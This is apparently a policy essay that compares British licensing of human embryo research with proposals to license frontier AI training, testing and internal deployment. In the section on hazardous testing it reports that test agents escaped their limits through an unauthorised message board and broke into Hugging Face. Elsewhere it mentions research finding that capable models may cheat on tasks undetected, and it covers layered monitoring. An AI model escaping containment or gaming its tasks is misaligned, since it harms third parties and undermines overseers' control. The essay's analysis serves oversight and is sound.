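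Neither of the two peer reviewers was satisfied at first. One doubted that the team could obtain enough normal embryos at an early enough stage, and could not support the research. The other questioned whether the design used as few embryos as possible and whether the team had enough experience of the techniques. One of them also suggested silencing genes with RNA interference instead. Niakan replied to both reviewers. The first then revised part of the review, and Niakan replied again. She was still sending clarifications the day before the meeting.

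Four board members made the decision on 14 January 2016, advised by a lawyer. They accepted that a shortage of suitable embryos might make the research less feasible, but did not think this should affect the licence. They preferred CRISPR-Cas9 to RNA interference because earlier studies suggested that it was efficient and precise. They also considered whether the research needed human embryos, and found that some of the gene products Niakan wanted to study were absent from mouse embryos at the same stage, and that stem cells could not replace an embryo in every respect.

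The committee also had to consider how many embryos the work would use. Over the previous three years the project had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which only 118 were good enough for research. In her replies to the reviewers, Niakan divided the new work into steps, each depending on the results of the one before, and estimated how many embryos each would need. The committee cited this plan when it accepted her numbers and again when it decided against a shorter licence.

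The committee renewed the licence for three years on one condition, that the team not begin any of the new work until a research ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had acknowledged evidence of the approval. Niakan had already promised to wait, but the condition made her promise enforceable, because the laboratory could have lost its licence if she broke it. The assurances that AI companies gave MPs in October 2026 are not enforceable in this way. The committee also asked to see the project's annual returns and said that any further application for the project must go to board members, so staff could not handle the next renewal as routine.

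Twelve weeks passed between the inspection and the decision, and the public announcement followed on 1 February. The whole process took longer than twelve weeks, but the minutes do not give the date of the application. The Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos* reported that the editing might begin a few months after that, and that Niakan's team would be the first outside China to do it.

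Outsiders could follow much of this, though not all. Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords, asked the government why Niakan had wanted to remove the word "surplus", and whether it would give Parliament copies of the information and consent forms for donors. The minister replied that the HFEA publishes the inspection report and the committee's minutes (UKPOL, *Lord Alton of Liverpool*, 2016). These documents summarise the reviewers' objections and give the committee's reasons, which is more than AI companies usually disclose about their decisions to go ahead with an experiment. But they begin with the formal application, so they don't show what Niakan first proposed to HFEA staff or whether she changed anything on their advice.

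### After the licence

A research licence holder must report to the HFEA every year how many embryos the project has created, used or disposed of. A team that wants to do something its licence doesn't cover has to apply for a variation. In January 2026, for example, the Human Embryo Research Centre asked to change its licensed activities, and the Licence Committee put off its decision until it had more information.

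At the end of 2025 there were 25 research licences in force, all for the full three years. They belonged to 23 centres, six of which also treated patients. New projects are rare. The HFEA's committees considered one application for a new research licence and eleven research renewals in 2024, and one new application and four renewals in 2025. Holders gave up three research licences over the two years. The HFEA did not suspend or revoke any licence in 2025, for research or for treatment, but in 2024 it suspended one centre for five months because of an immediate risk to safety.

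The HFEA refused no research applications between August 2025 and July 2026, according to its list of decisions. Its committees renewed nine research licences for three years each. In May 2026 they approved two new projects, one in Edinburgh and one at the Crick, but licensed each for only one year. The Edinburgh project came before the committee as an update on an application, which suggests that members had seen it before and had not been ready to approve it.

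### The complaint that the HFEA never refuses

The lack of refusals is an old complaint. David Jones, a bioethicist who wants the law to protect embryos better, raised it when the HFEA faced abolition, in a commentary for the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that covers fertility and genetics. He noted that the health secretary had admitted in 2008 that the HFEA had refused a research licence only once, and that the applicant had then won on appeal. Jones could not reconcile this "extraordinary record of never ultimately refusing a licence" with the stringent controls the Warnock committee promised.

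The health secretary's explanation was that the HFEA works closely with research teams while they develop their projects, so weak proposals improve or are dropped before a committee votes on them. Jones thought this made matters worse, because a regulator that helps shape a project has an interest in seeing it approved. He compared the HFEA to a fox guarding a chicken coop and doubted that a body so close to researchers could be independent of them.

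Jones was right that the health secretary's answer doesn't settle the matter. A regulator in close contact with applicants may be giving them firm guidance, or it may have come to share their point of view. But the absence of refusals proves less than he supposed, because clear law would lead to few refusals, as would lax enforcement. The 1990 Act sets out in advance what is forbidden, and scientists who know that an experiment is a crime will not usually apply for a licence to do it. The applications that reach the committee come from people who have read the rules, taken advice and obtained, or at least sought, ethics approval.

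There are also too few decisions to show much about how strict the committee is. If it refused one new project in ten and received one application a year, it would still have about a 35 per cent chance of going a decade without a refusal. Renewals add more decisions, but they concern teams that have already passed the tests once and have a record that inspectors can examine.

It is unclear whether the HFEA's record of never finally refusing a research licence, which Jones described, still stands. The health secretary's statement covers the years up to 2008, and the recent list of decisions shows no refusals between August 2025 and July 2026. A contested refusal in 2025 is also unlikely, since nobody made representations or appealed that year. The recent figures are consistent with an unbroken record, but these sources leave a gap of more than fifteen years.

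The HFEA does refuse applications in other parts of its work. A separate committee decides whether clinics may test embryos for particular inherited conditions. In 2025 it approved 96 per cent of the 57 items it considered, and in December it turned down a request concerning a rare form of anaemia. Those decisions involve a different legal test and far more cases, so they are weak evidence of how strict the Licence Committee is.

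### How to tell guidance from a rubber stamp

The best evidence of whether the HFEA's guidance is effective would come from comparing researchers' enquiry forms with their final applications. If the guidance is effective, the applications should differ in substance, for example by using fewer embryos, switching to animal tissue for part of the work, or dropping an experiment. Some enquiries should lead to no application because staff explained that the project would fail. If staff mostly help researchers describe an unchanged project in language that the committee will accept, the forms and applications should differ mainly in wording. Somebody without a stake in the result would have to make the comparison, and would need access to the enquiries that didn't lead to applications.

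Another test would be to give a sample of past applications, with the outcomes removed, to a second panel that had never dealt with the applicants. If the new panel wanted to reject projects that the HFEA had approved, that would support Jones's suspicion. It would also help to know how often a hostile peer review leads to a change in the research, since review is a weak obstacle if applicants can always overcome an objection by writing a longer reply.

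The Crick case offers some evidence for each side. The reviewers' questions led to a staged plan with numbers, which the committee relied on. The delay over ethics approval resulted in a binding condition. But the committee gave Niakan everything she had asked for, and the minutes do not record that she dropped or reduced any experiment. They also don't make clear whether the reviewer who had been unable to support the research changed their mind. The review was more than a formality, since the committee examined the objections and gave reasons for its answers. However, the application was strong and came from a laboratory with a ten-year record, so the case doesn't show what the HFEA would do with a weak one.

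An AI regulator would probably face the same accusation, and sooner, because it would deal with only a handful of companies, need to talk to them before they designed their experiments, and might go years without refusing anyone. It could prepare by keeping each developer's first proposal and publishing, once commercial secrecy allowed, what had changed by the time it granted the licence. The HFEA could do the same with its enquiry forms.

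## Where the law would draw its lines

A licensing law for research has to state which experiments need a licence and which are banned outright. The 1990 Act does both. People who want clear limits on AI usually have in mind the Act's most famous ban, the 14-day rule.

### Fourteen days

The Act bars the HFEA from letting anyone keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a band of cells that forms at about two weeks and marks the line from the future head to the future tail. The 14 days are counted from the day somebody begins to create the embryo, excluding any time it spends in a freezer. A laboratory can therefore prove that it has obeyed the law with little more than dated records, which an inspector can check.

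The Warnock committee heard several suggestions before it chose this limit. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and the British Medical Association preferred 14. Other witnesses wanted research to stop when an embryo would finish implanting in the womb. The committee accepted that development is continuous, with no single biological point after which keeping an embryo alive becomes wrong, but it wanted a precise limit to allay public anxiety. It based the limit on the primitive streak because this marks the start of an individual's development. Until about then, an embryo can still split into identical twins. Most authorities put the streak at about 15 days, so a limit of 14 left a small margin.

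People can dispute these reasons. Someone who gives an embryo full moral status from fertilisation will not care about twinning, and someone who cares only about pain could allow several more weeks. But people who rejected the committee's reasons could still accept its time limit, and they could all tell whether a laboratory had kept to it.

The rule also barely restricted scientists at first, because no laboratory in 1984 could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days. Teams in Britain and the United States first grew embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016, and they ended their experiments because of the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, when they might otherwise have kept them alive.

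Many scientists therefore want a later limit. They know little about how embryos develop after day 14, and think that studying this could help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. The HFEA has proposed 28 days, by which time researchers can begin to learn from tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy. The Nuffield Council has found some public support for an extension, but its review, planned for autumn 2026, set out to map the options rather than argue for one. An opponent could object that a limit does little to restrain research if Parliament moves it as soon as it gets in the way. That is a fair worry, though the Warnock committee never claimed that anything decisive happens at exactly 14 days.

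A limit is fairly easy to agree on when nobody can reach it yet. Embryologists took more than thirty years to reach theirs, but AI developers would probably reach a similar limit much sooner.

### Things that resemble embryos

A limit counted in days works only once the law has defined an embryo. The 1990 Act at first described an embryo as one in which fertilisation was complete. In 2001 the High Court held that this left out embryos made by cloning, which skips fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks, higher courts then overturned the ruling, and in 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition.

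Stem-cell-based embryo models now raise the problem again. Scientists grow these structures from human stem cells, without fertilising an egg, and the cells organise themselves into something like part or all of an early embryo. *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025) dates the first human models to 2021. Some models imitate a whole embryo in its first week, so that researchers can study implantation, a stage at which many pregnancies fail. Others imitate only certain tissues. One recent kind shows how the beginnings of the spinal cord form alongside those of the trunk's muscles and bones, which happens in an embryo at around day 28. Scientists in Britain may study that process in a model, but it is a crime to study it in an embryo.

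Most lawyers think embryo models fall outside the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act's definition of an embryo, so the models need no HFEA licence and have no 14-day limit. Cave explained this in *How can we regulate embryo model research without stifling it?* (2024), while she was leading the Nuffield Council's working group on the subject. Since 2024, British scientists have had a voluntary code of practice for this work, under which an oversight committee reviews each project. Other rules cover the stem cells used to grow the models.

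A better definition is hard to write because the science keeps changing and embryo models differ so much. People mostly classify the models by their purpose and by how closely they resemble an embryo, and countries don't agree on what an embryo is either. Cave distinguishes a model, which imitates an embryo, from a replica, which would reproduce one closely. She thinks today's structures are all models, and that it will be hard to predict or define when one becomes a replica. She also doubts that every replica would need the same rules as an embryo.

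The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to amend the Act to state that embryo models are legally distinct from embryos. The amended Act would also ban a few things outright, such as placing an embryo model in a person or an animal for reproduction. It would also set up a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator tries out flexible rules on real projects before making them permanent. Until then, the Council supports the voluntary code.

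In PoliticsHome's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research*, the Council's director, Danielle Hamm, explains the reason for acting early. She says that if the science got ahead of what the public would accept, a minister or a court might suddenly classify embryo models as embryos and impose all the embryo rules on them. Something similar has happened in Australia, where the legal definition of an embryo includes other entities that could develop as far as the primitive streak. The authorities decided that some models met this definition, and the research more or less stopped.

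The proposal is sensible because it fixes only the limits that almost everyone accepts and leaves the rest adjustable. But a ban on implantation would not prevent someone from creating an embryo model that could feel pain, which the Council mentions as the kind of development that might cause an outcry.

Britain's narrow definition of an embryo has left a gap, and Australia's broad one has stopped useful work. Lawmakers who try to define dangerous AI research run both risks, and they lack a central case that everyone agrees on, as the ordinary embryo is in embryo law.

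### Counting computation

Training compute is the closest thing in AI to a number of days. It is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model, and a common rule of thumb estimates it as follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

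Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. An inspector could check this estimate against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the run would take about 65 days.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans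 and report serious incidents to the state. Training the example model took 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Its developer would not need permission to train it in either place.

Compute has advantages as a legal threshold. A company has to plan a large training run in detail, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use and can apply for a licence before starting. Small university projects fall so far below the threshold that researchers can tell without a lawyer that they don't need a licence.

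But the relation between compute and danger changes, whereas an embryo develops at the same speed as it did in 1984. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they cut the amount needed to a third each year, a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 1.2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. It would then be well below the EU's threshold but just as dangerous. A fixed threshold would also cover a growing number of harmless models as chips became cheaper and ordinary companies trained larger models.

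A count of training operations can also understate what a model can do or how dangerous it is. A developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one, with little computation, by training the small model on the large one's answers. A model may also perform far better when it has more time to work on a problem, or when many copies work together with good software tools, and the count excludes that computation because it isn't training. A specialised model of viruses or proteins could be dangerous even if it was trained with a small fraction of 10^25 operations.

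Lawmakers have tried to deal with some of this. California counts later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model towards the total. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, and California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027. A British law would also need a way to update its threshold, because one set in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2029.

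### The EU's exemption for research

The EU's threshold gives little control over research, because Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions. The Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The EU's lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid hindering research.

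A company that intends to sell its model can't normally use the scientific exemption, but it can rely on the other exemption until release. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means planned trials outside the laboratory. It is doubtful whether an accidental escape like the one that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 would count as such a trial.

The Commission may still hear about a model while it is in development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to assess risks during development. But the EU has chosen to regulate mainly the models that frontier research produces. A British regulator modelled on the HFEA would have to start with the research itself, which the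 EU left out, so it could not simply copy the EU's law.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A limit could instead depend on what a model can do, such as break into a secure network or help a novice make a biological weapon. That would tie the limit more closely to the harms it is meant to prevent. It would also cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold missed.

The main difficulty is timing, because at the start of a training run the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The developer can test unfinished versions during training and stop if one reaches the limit, but by then the work that the licence was supposed to control is well under way.

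A failed test is also less conclusive than a successful one. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor instructions or too little time. AISI research described in a law firm's note (Mondaq, 2026) suggests that more capable models may cheat, by pursuing a task in ways its rules forbid, in ways that are harder to detect. Inspectors enforcing a limit on an embryo's age don't face this problem, because they only need to count days.

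Capability tests are better for deciding whether a developer may continue than whether it needs a licence. A licence could require tests at fixed points in a training run and state which results mean the developer must stop and report.

### The UK bill and its definition by outcome

The most ambitious attempt to draw a line in British law is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from the draft ControlAI published before Sobel introduced the bill.

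ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. After the bill was introduced, Mondaq quoted nearly identical wording from it.

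This definition will not go out of date when engineers find more efficient ways to train models, and it identifies the outcome that its supporters fear. But a developer can't tell when a system is about to reach that point, and so can't stop just before it. No test short of a real confrontation could show that a system was able to defeat the army, yet a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Other parts of the definition might be too broad. A hacking agent that the police couldn't trace would arguably be circumventing them, and a court would have to decide how much damage to national security was serious.

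The campaigners have also changed their definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal under which a system counted as superintelligence only if it could compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The newer definition doesn't mention international stability. Careful people working for the same cause drew two different boundaries, which suggests that the concept is far less settled than the limit in days used for embryo research.

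Alongside the definition, the draft has rules on what it calls precursors, and these would have most of the practical effect. The Home Secretary would have to specify compute as a precursor "resource". Large suppliers that the Home Secretary had designated would keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one used and, where known, for what. The draft sets no compute threshold for developers.

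The Home Secretary would also have to list four precursor "skills", which are attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A model has a skill if it can use that skill without meaningful human direction. Some of the definitions are broad. For example, an agent that ran a profitable online shop by itself and could spend the profits on more computing might well have the financial skill.

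Developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in these skills by filtering their training data, avoiding rewarding the behaviour, and watching for other abilities that might carry over. The last duty would be hard to perform because a model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs usually gets better at exploiting them. An improvement counts as material if an expert would consider it meaningful, so the limit is relative to the model's earlier level rather than fixed. The Home Secretary would have to publish the reasoning behind the precautions and review it at least every six months, which is a good idea regardless of the merits of the other rules.

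The penalties would be much harsher than those in the 1990 Act. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards a superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the relevant models, data and equipment to be destroyed, unless an investigation needed them. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Good intentions would be no defence to a charge of intentional development, nor would the fact that the work was a by-product of other research. A company that deliberately trained a model to attack networks, so that hospitals could find their weaknesses first, would therefore be at serious risk of prosecution.

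The draft does not provide for research licences. The HFEA can permit an experiment that would otherwise be a crime, but under the draft a developer would have to judge for itself whether its work was lawful, and could find out for certain only in court. The draft resembles embryo law only in its outright prohibition.

### What has happened to the bill

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had written to the Prime Minister in support. The government refused to back the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

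The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, was due on Friday 13 November, but it appears that no debate took place. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP. That debate could hardly be the first if MPs had debated Sobel's bill five days earlier. Private members' bills rarely become law and are often used to put pressure on ministers, according to another law firm's note on Mondaq. This one is very unlikely to pass without government support.

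### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law with a similar aim but a different structure. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. It is closer to the HFEA than Sobel's bill is in one respect, because a public body would eventually examine particular models and developers could then resume work.

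Accounts of the bill's definition of superintelligence differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, defines it as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the main test as superiority to humans in most domains, which may only be a loose paraphrase. The exact wording matters a great deal because one could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, while fewer people would say they are superior in most domains.

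The pause applies to systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU's Act uses the same threshold, but it would require the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model to test it and report on it, while the American bill would make that developer stop until the new department was ready. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under the bill, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Landes reported in November that the Senate and House versions were still in committee.

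### AI that builds AI

Both bills try to stop AI systems from taking over the research that produces their successors, the danger that most worries Christiano. The Prime Minister has called it a "dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street, and has proposed four international guardrails. For example, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The guardrails are goals, and none sets a threshold that a court could apply.

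The American bill would draw its line at what a system can do. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw models that are already in use. The article also notes that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is a matter of opinion.

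A ban on possessing current models goes well beyond a pause in development, though supporters who want a pause might say that outlawing those models is the point. Casar himself has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improvement.

The British draft would make it an offence to pursue the goal of having AI systems carry out AI research to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Engineers could still use AI to write code and suggest experiments, as long as a person decided what to do next.

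This line is better than the American one because a company can comply without destroying its models, and its records should show who approved what. But a researcher could also comply while exercising very little control, by clicking "yes" on forty experiments a day that were all designed by an AI system and are too complex to follow. Someone in a fertility laboratory could likewise sign the daily log without looking in the incubator, but an inspector could still find out that the embryo was 14 days old. Nobody has an equally simple way to tell whether a person understood an experiment before approving it. A regulator could at least require a named person to explain each major decision in writing, and could question that person about a sample of them.

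### Crimes and applications

How exact a line has to be depends on the consequences of crossing it. People who could face a life sentence need to know beforehand where the line is, and they can't work that out from terms like "serious damage" or "material improvement". A cruder line will do if crossing it means having to apply for a licence. A threshold of 10^25 operations would bring in some harmless models, whose developers would lose time and money but could still get permission.

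Parliament could therefore require a licence for training above a compute threshold, let the regulator call in smaller models that look dangerous, and leave judgements about models' abilities to the licensing process. Training above the threshold without a licence would be a crime, which a court could establish from chip records and electricity bills. The 1990 Act treats unlicensed embryo research in much the same way, since the prosecutor must prove that the work took place without a licence but not that it did any harm.

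The outright prohibition is harder to copy. A rule against AI research that no person directs is the best candidate so far, since people with very different views of the technology might accept it and companies can comply with it today. However, nobody was close to breaking the 14-day rule in 1984, which is not true of this rule.

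## What an AI research regulator would cover

A compute threshold determines which companies must apply for a licence, but not what they must show or what the regulator can do if a model proves more dangerous than forecast partway through training.

*Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the best British starting point. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The country has no agreed definition of unacceptable harm, no legal right of access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and too little control over training, testing and internal deployment. Companies don't have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents, and nobody can order them to stop. The committee also found weak safeguards for releases that a company cannot undo, unclear liability, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

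According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants safeguards to apply while a system is still in development. An HFEA-style regulator would need all the powers the committee proposes and the power to refuse permission at the start.

Ministers normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal response is due in January 2027. In September, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham has since announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. Neither the Cabinet committee nor the compact would give anyone power over AI training runs.

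### Setting the acceptable risk

A regulator can refuse a licence only for reasons the law allows. The Commons committee would leave ministers to set the limits, and says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know the evidence behind those limits and how to challenge them.

In some industries the limit can be a number. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, says an industrial hazard should expose a member of the public to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Engineers can estimate that chance for a chemical plant because they know how often valves and tanks have failed in the past, but nobody has such figures for an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

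Ministers would do better to describe the defences they require. They could rule, for example, that no company may train a model above the threshold unless it can protect the weights from a well-funded criminal gang, or that nobody may test a model's hacking skills on a machine with an internet connection. Inspectors can check whether companies comply with rules like these. Ministers should be open that the rules would reduce the risk without specifying how much remained.

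### Planning a large training run

Before a training run starts, the developer knows where the chips are, what the training data contains and which employees could copy the weights, but it can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do. The regulator should therefore base its first decision mainly on security and planning.

The developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In it, the developer would forecast the model's abilities from smaller models built in the same way, describe how the weights would be protected, list the tests planned during training, and say which results would lead it to stop the run. The regulator could refuse permission if security was too weak or the developer had no credible plan for a bad result. It could also license a smaller run than the one requested.

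Anthropic recently made a decision of this kind for itself. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, from November to January for its next model to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A licence would hold a less careful competitor to the same standard.

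Amodei also wants some of this in law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November he published an outline for American legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. This is weaker than requiring them to get permission, because a company could find alarming risks and still proceed. Amodei's outline partly addresses this by letting the government block training under certain conditions.

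### During training

During a run, the developer would send the regulator test results at the points fixed in the licence, along with records of the computation used. The regulator could order a pause, as the Commons committee proposes, or attach new conditions.

Pausing a training run is technically easy because developers save copies of the model at regular intervals and can resume from the latest one. The main cost is idle hardware. If a company rents 16,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a pause costs it about $768,000 a day. Ten days would cost nearly $8 million, and the two months that an HFEA applicant can lose by narrowly missing a committee meeting would cost about $46 million. The company might find other work for the chips, but a regulator that can pause training still needs people who can decide within days whether it may resume.

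A regulator's grounds for pausing AI development matter as much as its power to do so. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That test is reasonable for emergencies but poor for routine supervision, because a half-trained model on a locked server rarely puts anybody in imminent danger. Amodei suggests blocking further training when a model's abilities pass a set level and its safeguards have not improved to match. Officials could apply his test earlier, though they would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

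After pretraining, developers adjust a model almost daily, so it would be impractical for an AI company to apply for a licence variation each time, as an embryo laboratory does. The Commons committee would require reassessment after "material changes" in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. The licence would have to give examples of such changes, such as connecting the model to the internet or removing a filter that blocks questions about weapons.

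### Hazardous testing

Testers have to ask a model to attack a computer network to find out whether it can. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She wrote that the agents had got past their limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

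A regulator would want to know which machines the model could reach, which passwords it could find, who would be watching, and how quickly they could shut it down. The developer could support its answers with results from a rehearsal in which its own staff try to escape from the test environment. The regulator could refuse the experiment, require an isolated network, or ask the developer to try a less capable model first, since testers can often check their equipment that way.

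Strict rules could discourage testing. A company that needs a month to get permission for each test will run fewer tests and know less about its model, which will make the public less safe. Frontier developers run far too many tests for a committee to consider them one by one. The regulator could instead approve a test environment and the kinds of experiment allowed in it, and require a separate application only for experiments outside those limits. The HFEA's inspectors similarly assess a laboratory's premises and planned procedures rather than attending each experiment.

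Compulsory reporting would also do the most good in testing, and the Commons committee wants it to cover near misses as well as accidents. OpenAI told the public about the July escape and also notified the European Commission's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. British law had no equivalent to the EU's reporting requirement. Reports of near misses could alert other companies to flaws in their own test environments, but a company has little reason to publicise an accident it narrowly avoided.

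### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, gives priority to two dangers, that people might lose control of the systems and that a company might quietly build up enough economic power to weaken governments and society. It recommends several layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but still one in ten if they all missed the same actions. A regulator would therefore need evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons, for example because one relies on a human reviewer and another on a different company's model.

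The developer would have to state what the model could access, how much of the company's AI research it did, which decisions people still made and how the company monitored it. The regulator could allow some uses and refuse others. For instance, it might let employees use a new model to draft documents but not to design the model's successor.

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait in the meantime, InfoCom reports. The shorter wait is understandable, because a company that waits alone gives its competitors a lead, whereas a law would delay them all. A 90-day wait could slow self-improvement considerably. If a company produced a new model every four months, each would be available for AI research for only about a month before the next arrived. But the wait makes the model safer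 only if somebody uses the time to examine it and can extend the wait if the results are bad.

A regulator could limit computing power instead of time. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations from California's governor that would allow a cap on how much computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. The legislature has not yet acted on them. An inspector could check a cap against computer logs more easily than a rule about "meaningful" human control. Companies might respond by getting more research out of each chip, so the cap would need regular review.

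### Release

Before release, the developer would update its safety case with results from the finished model, and independent testers would check them. Under the Commons committee's plan, the regulator could delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service later if the company couldn't control the risks. This is the most familiar part of the scheme. Much of it resembles the approval of a new medicine, and it draws less than the other parts on the HFEA's regulation of research.

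The regulator should require separate approval to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. To get approval, the developer would have to show that the model would remain safe even if a hostile user retrained it to remove the safeguards. The regulator should be able to allow a commercial service while refusing publication.

A British refusal would have a limited effect, since most of the leading developers are abroad. A regulator could stop a foreign company from selling a model in Britain but not from training it, and British users could still download weights published elsewhere. The earlier stages of the scheme would apply mainly to work done in Britain, including Google DeepMind's.

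### Which proposals reach research

The choice between licensing development and licensing deployment predates the present bills. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom then worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, considered both in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A development licence can prevent a dangerous model from being built, while a deployment licence leaves everything before release to the company. That autumn the British government took a gentler course in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), encouraging companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit. Many of the documents a licensing body would ask for began as these voluntary policies.

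The current proposals differ in how far back they go from the finished product.

| Proposal | Main control | Reach into research |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee's regulator | Orders to pause, delay, prohibit or suspend | Training, testing and internal deployment, without a licence to begin |
| Joint Committee's oversight body | Possible approval before high-risk systems are released or deployed | Duty on designers and developers to look for human rights risks |
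| Lord Holmes's AI Authority | Coordination of existing regulators | Records of training data, and audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside review and incident reporting | Plans for severe risks, and an emergency power over development in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Slight, because the licence concerns release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and safety standards | Tests before internal deployment, and limits on the growth of capabilities |

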